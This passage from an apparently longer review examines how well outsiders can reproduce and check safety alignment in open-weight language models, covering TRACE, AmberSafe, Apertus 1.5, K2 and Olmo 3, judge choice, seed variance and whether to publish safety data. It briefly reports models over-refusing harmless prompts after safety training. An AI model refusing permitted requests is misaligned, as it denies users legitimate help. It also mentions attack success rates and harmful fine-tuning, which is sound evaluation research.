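The patch was tested on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B after they had been fine-tuned on harmful data alone or on harmful data mixed with data for a useful task. Before the patch, 1% to 20% of the models' answers were safe. Afterwards, all answers were safe in the models trained on harmful data alone, and 94% to 100% were safe in those trained on mixed data. Accuracy on the useful tasks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. An older repair method, SafeDelta, made 98% to 100% of answers safe in the models trained on mixed data but cut Llama's accuracy in mathematics from 40% to 2%. Training the patch takes about 21 minutes, and applying it takes less than half a second per model.

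The size of the measured improvement depends heavily on the judge. For one of the harmful datasets, a safety classifier rated only 5% to 10% of the unpatched models' answers safe, while a GPT-5.6 judge using StrongREJECT's scoring guide classified 58% of an unpatched model's answers as refusals. After the patch, the GPT-5.6 judge classified 96% as refusals. Both judges measured a clear improvement, but one measured more than twice as much improvement as the other.

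Li and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and there is reason to expect some. The patch is trained on a single stock sentence, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request", and in Kim and Kim's experiments stock phrases made models refuse harmless prompts more often. The patched model's MMLU score fell by only 0.3 points, but few MMLU questions sound dangerous. Li and colleagues also did not test safety after purely harmless fine-tuning, which is the more common case.

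Of these repairs, TRACE is the least suited to open releases, because it assumes that a company hosts the model and keeps both the parameters and the patch private. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can leave the patch off.

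## Can others reproduce a safety-aligned release and its results?

Nobody outside a company can check a private patch like TRACE. How much outsiders can check an open release depends on what the developer published. They can run safety tests on almost any open-weight chat model, but they can retrain very few of these models from the base model. They can try the safety data on another base model only if the developer released that data.

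### Rerunning, retraining and transferring

| Task | What it tests | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the published tests on the released model | Whether the reported score is right | The chat model, its template and system prompt, the test prompts, the decoding settings and the judge |
| Retraining the chat variant from the base model | Whether the stated data and method produce that model | The base checkpoint, all post-training data, the code and settings, and any model that wrote or scored answers during training |
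| Using the safety data on another base model | Whether the gain depends on the original model | The safety data, a second base model, and a control trained without the safety data |

Rerunning tests takes the least computing, but checking a gain also requires the model it was measured against. Small differences in software can also change the score. When Apertus 1.5 came out, users needed modified versions of two standard programs to run it, according to Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the model's page on Hugging Face. On the same page, the developers advise users to download updated parameters every six months, so testers have to record which version they used.

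The scoring program can matter even more. *Apertus 1.5* tested another open model, EuroVLM, on questions about diagrams. EuroVLM answered about three quarters of them in prose instead of choosing a lettered option. The standard program accepted only letters and scored the model at 15.8%, while a more tolerant program scored the same answers at 64.3%. This wasn't a safety test, but keyword matching can misjudge refusals in a similar way. If a developer publishes raw outputs, outsiders can rescore them and find out whether a different result comes from the model or the scoring.

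Retraining takes much more hardware. One preference stage for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 took just under 12 hours on 96 GPUs, and the 70-billion-parameter version needed 576 GPUs for a similar time. Even the original developers got a misleading result when the final alignment stage damaged the larger model's mathematical ability, and they left that stage out of the release. They later traced the damage to inconsistent settings for the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. With the settings corrected, the stage left most abilities unchanged. An outsider who copied the data and method without the corrected settings could easily have concluded that the method doesn't work on large models.

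Training another base model on the data shows how general a gain is. *How I Aligned Your Model* did this with Apertus, Olmo and Llama, and all three became safer, though Olmo also over-refused more. Its preference pairs came from the fine-tuned model's own answers, so anyone repeating the work on a new base model should generate new pairs by the same procedure instead of reusing the old ones.

### Amber, AmberChat and AmberSafe

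LLM360, a project that aims to publish everything needed to rebuild a language model, released its first models in December 2023. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes Amber, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 1.26 trillion tokens of text. The team saved 360 checkpoints and published the training data in pieces that match them. They also released two fine-tuned versions, AmberChat and AmberSafe, as separate downloads, so outsiders can test the models before and after safety training.

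The Hugging Face page for LLM360's AmberSafe model lists one safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 330,000 pairs of answers. The team kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, then used DPO to make the safe answer more likely. The page doesn't give the number of pairs kept.

AmberSafe's page gives AmberChat as its starting point, while the paper says the team started from checkpoint 355, not the last one, and first trained it on ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Both could be true, because the paper mentions an early AmberChat trained only on ShareGPT, whereas the main AmberChat recipe uses a different set of instructions. If so, the AmberChat that people can download is not the model AmberSafe came from, and comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the safety data.

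| Model | Helpfulness in chat (MT-Bench, out of 10) | TruthfulQA (%) | General knowledge (MMLU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 2.49 | 34.0 | 30.8 |
| AmberChat | 5.43 | 40.7 | 38.9 |
| AmberSafe | 4.73 | 55.4 | 37.8 |

The AmberSafe page gives only MT-Bench scores, which show that AmberSafe was less helpful than AmberChat. The paper adds four general tests. AmberSafe's rise on TruthfulQA is the closest result to a safety gain, but neither source reports a test on harmful requests. In *RLHF*, a discussion on Amber's page, sanduntg asked about training with human feedback, and the maintainers described AmberSafe as "one experiment with DPO". All three models are public, so anyone can still run the missing safety tests.

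Researchers have already used Amber's intermediate checkpoints for work that the finished model alone wouldn't allow. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) studied trustworthiness throughout Amber's pretraining. At a checkpoint about halfway through, a simple classifier could already detect patterns linked to trustworthiness in the model's internal activity. The study then used signals from that checkpoint to steer AmberChat.

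Nobody could repeat Amber's pretraining exactly. Liu and colleagues skipped four of the 360 pieces of data because they made training fail. They also didn't save the optimizer states, the running averages that guide each update, so these started from scratch whenever training resumed. The paper's comparison of open models nevertheless lists Amber as releasing its optimizer states, so such tables are worth checking against the released files.

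Amber also shows how hard it is to rebuild a model from a partial description. The team copied the architecture of Meta's LLaMA 7B and followed its training settings as closely as possible, but didn't have Meta's exact data. Amber averaged 45.2% on four general tests, compared with 49.7% for LLaMA, although Amber had trained on more text. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the missing details about the data.

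### Apertus and its charter

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS released Apertus 1.0 in September 2025, with its parameters, training code, data pipelines and intermediate checkpoints. They also published a charter of principles for the model's behaviour. The charter draws on Swiss constitutional values, as The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports. In slides from April, CSCS (2026) adds that the developers trained this behaviour without direct human feedback.

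Apertus 1.5 followed on 14 July 2026, with a promise to publish a technical report and intermediate checkpoints "in the coming weeks". The report appeared in October. It describes how the charter enters training for the 8-billion-parameter model:

1. The model answers a prompt from a public safety dataset.
2. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the answer and the charter, then writes feedback on how to follow the charter more closely.
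3. The model recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer with the feedback added to the prompt.
4. Training moves the model towards those probabilities when it sees the prompt alone.

This stage resembles the safety context distillation in Llama 2-Chat, but uses feedback on each answer instead of a fixed instruction. An outsider can repeat it because the charter is public, the report names the judge, and no paid annotators are needed. The stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours on 128 GPUs. The developers also tried having the model criticise its own answers. This improved agreement with the charter (a win rate of 73.2%, compared with 67.4%) but lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, so they kept the separate judge.

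A model can agree more with the charter without becoming much safer. The earlier DPO stage, which did not train on the charter, raised the smaller model's charter score by 22.5 points but its safety score by only 3.9. The charter score may therefore partly reflect how good the answers are in general.

The published preference pairs don't fully document the smaller model's training either. The developers trained it only with online DPO, in which the current model writes 12 answers to each prompt and a judge picks the best and worst. The published pairs come from a fixed dataset used for the 70-billion-parameter model. Repeating the smaller model's training therefore means running the judge again, and small early differences will change the answers that later steps learn from.

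Because the fine-tuning data is public, outsiders can at least see what the model was fine-tuned on. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) counts about 16,000 refusal examples among 3.7 million text conversations, or 0.4%. It also points out that the developers' safety evaluation covered neither Romansh nor Swiss German.

### What five releases disclose

A dash means that no public release is known.

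| Item | K2 | Olmo 3 | Apertus 1.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for every size |
| Safety prompts | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Safety answers | Mostly | Yes | Yes, except online pairs | No | No |
| Training code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Intermediate checkpoints | 140 from pretraining | Yes, including post-training | Yes, including post-training | No | No |
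| Evaluation code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some tests | – |
| Judge for safety scores | Not named | Named | Named | – | – |
| Raw test outputs | General tests of the base model | – | – | – | – |

The training code entries in the last two columns follow the comparison by CSCS, which also found that neither Meta nor Qwen makes its training data available. CSCS helps develop Apertus, so it has an interest in the comparison, but Liu and colleagues had found much the same in 2023. Meta and Qwen had disclosed the training settings for Llama 2 and the first Qwen model, but not the pretraining data, code or intermediate checkpoints.

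Intermediate checkpoints from post-training are especially useful for finding the stage at which a change began. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested OLMo-32B at each training stage on culturally sensitive questions. The model refused more of them after DPO, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate. Outside researchers can't do the same for Llama or Qwen, because Meta and Alibaba have released only the base and final models.

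K2 scores well in the table, but its safety gain is hard to check. Liu and colleagues report scores for the model without safety training, and IFM's *K2 Chat*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists those same scores under an earlier release from June 2024. The update also targeted mathematics, coding and tool use, and the score for school mathematics rose from 60.7% to 77.1%. The 26-point safety gain therefore reflects all the changes between two product releases, not just the safety data.

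The records are also inconsistent about how much safety data the earlier release had. The K2 report lists 2,410 examples, but a data table under that version's heading on the model's page lists about 100 million tokens of safety and alignment data, or about 200,000 examples at the stated average length. If the table is right, the comparison model had already had substantial safety training, and the safety data as a whole may have had a larger effect than the 26 points indicate.

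### What stands in the way of retraining

Missing files are the most obvious obstacle to reproduction, even for projects that intend to publish everything. In the Hugging Face discussion *Stage 2 Dataset Table Looks Incorrect, Copied from K2-Chat*, Joey pointed out that one of K2's data tables described the wrong dataset, some pretraining files were missing, and there was no link to the safety data. A maintainer confirmed the table error and said the team might have forgotten to upload the files. The maintainer also said the team might be unable to release some culture-related prompts soon, but was "pretty sure" they didn't affect performance. Confirming that would require training with and without those prompts, which outsiders can't do without access to them.

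Answers written by closed models can be hard to reproduce. Companies update and withdraw their models, so someone who has the prompts and instructions may not be able to get the same answers. The K2 report says that "GPT" wrote the safety answers but doesn't name a version. New answers can change the result, as may have happened when the Olmo 3 Think team replaced WildJailbreak's original answers. Developers therefore have good reason to publish the answers as well as the prompts and instructions.

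Licences can prevent some people from using data that is otherwise public. AmberSafe's parameters are licensed for commercial use, but its safety dataset is for non-commercial use only. A university could therefore retrain the model, but a company might need permission. K2's sources also include a non-commercial dataset. The Apertus developers avoid this problem by excluding material with restrictive licences, which leaves them with less data.

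### How far repeated results move

Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, because a random seed determines choices such as the order of the examples. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and a developer trains each of two models n times, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is about:

1.96 × s × √(2/n)

Suppose s is 3 points. With one run of each model, the margin is 8.3 points, so a measured 5-point gain could be due to chance. With five runs of each, the margin falls to 3.7 points and the same gain would be convincing. The limited number of test prompts adds further uncertainty.

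Few developers measure how much safety scores vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The Tülu 3 team found little variation, but in an average over many tests, which is steadier than a single safety score. Lu and colleagues also found little variation in how much DPO reduced refusals. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), which trained several models to refuse harmful Arabic requests and answer harmless ones, found less stable results. It describes one model, Fanar, as "threshold-sensitive across seeds", which suggests that whether the model met a cut-off depended partly on the seed. This is plausible, since a model that is almost equally likely to refuse or comply can switch after a small change in its parameters.

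No independent team seems to have published a full rerun of the safety scores for K2-Chat, Olmo 3 or Apertus. The nearest evidence comes from two teams that happened to test the same model, Llama 3 8B, on HarmBench. Niu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 7.5%, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured 5.8%. The second figure, from 240 prompts, has a margin of error of about three points, so the two results are consistent.

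Changing the test settings can move results much further, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they allowed 50 tries per prompt instead of one. If a rerun doesn't match a published score, the cause may therefore be an unstated setting rather than a mistake by either team.

### Should developers publish safety data?

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists who met in 2024. It argues that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny and letting people from different cultures shape the safeguards. It also quotes CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as saying that security specialists agree open tools help defenders more than they help attackers, who often obtain such tools anyway. The participants were already committed to openness, and their conclusions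 are a considered position rather than experimental results.

Some direct evidence supports their view. Because Olmo 3's training data is public, outsiders were able to find examples in its post-training mix that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests. Public data also saves work. The Apertus 1.5 developers took their preference prompts from Olmo 3's data and wrote new answers.

The case for withholding data depends on what it contains. Anyone can write a plainly harmful request, so publishing one with a refusal gives an attacker very little. Unsafe answers are riskier to publish because they may contain usable instructions and someone could train a model to imitate them. Large collections of disguised requests can also serve as ready-made attacks. Published test prompts carry a different risk, because they can end up in later training data.

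In the K2 report, Liu and colleagues argue that releasing their model adds no risk because better open-weight models, such as Llama 3, already exist. This argument is reasonable for a model that is weaker than existing ones, but it wouldn't justify releasing the strongest open model, and it doesn't settle whether to publish harmful data.

Developers should therefore normally publish requests and refusals, and be more careful with unsafe answers and new kinds of attack. If they withhold the unsafe answers, nobody else can repeat DPO training such as AmberSafe's. Giving vetted researchers access to the full pairs would preserve most of the scientific value. A form like the one for downloading Apertus 1.5, which asks for contact details and agreement to a usage policy, would deter casual misuse but probably not a determined attacker.

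### What a release needs to report

For others to check its safety gain, a release needs to include:

- the chat model, its base model and a general-only control, with exact version numbers
- every safety prompt and answer used in training, or a count and description of anything withheld
- the name and version of each model that wrote or scored training answers, with its instructions
- the training code, settings, tokenizer and chat template for each stage
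- the test prompts, system prompt, decoding settings, scoring code and judge version
- the raw answers of every model in the comparison
- results on both harmful and harmless prompts from several training runs.
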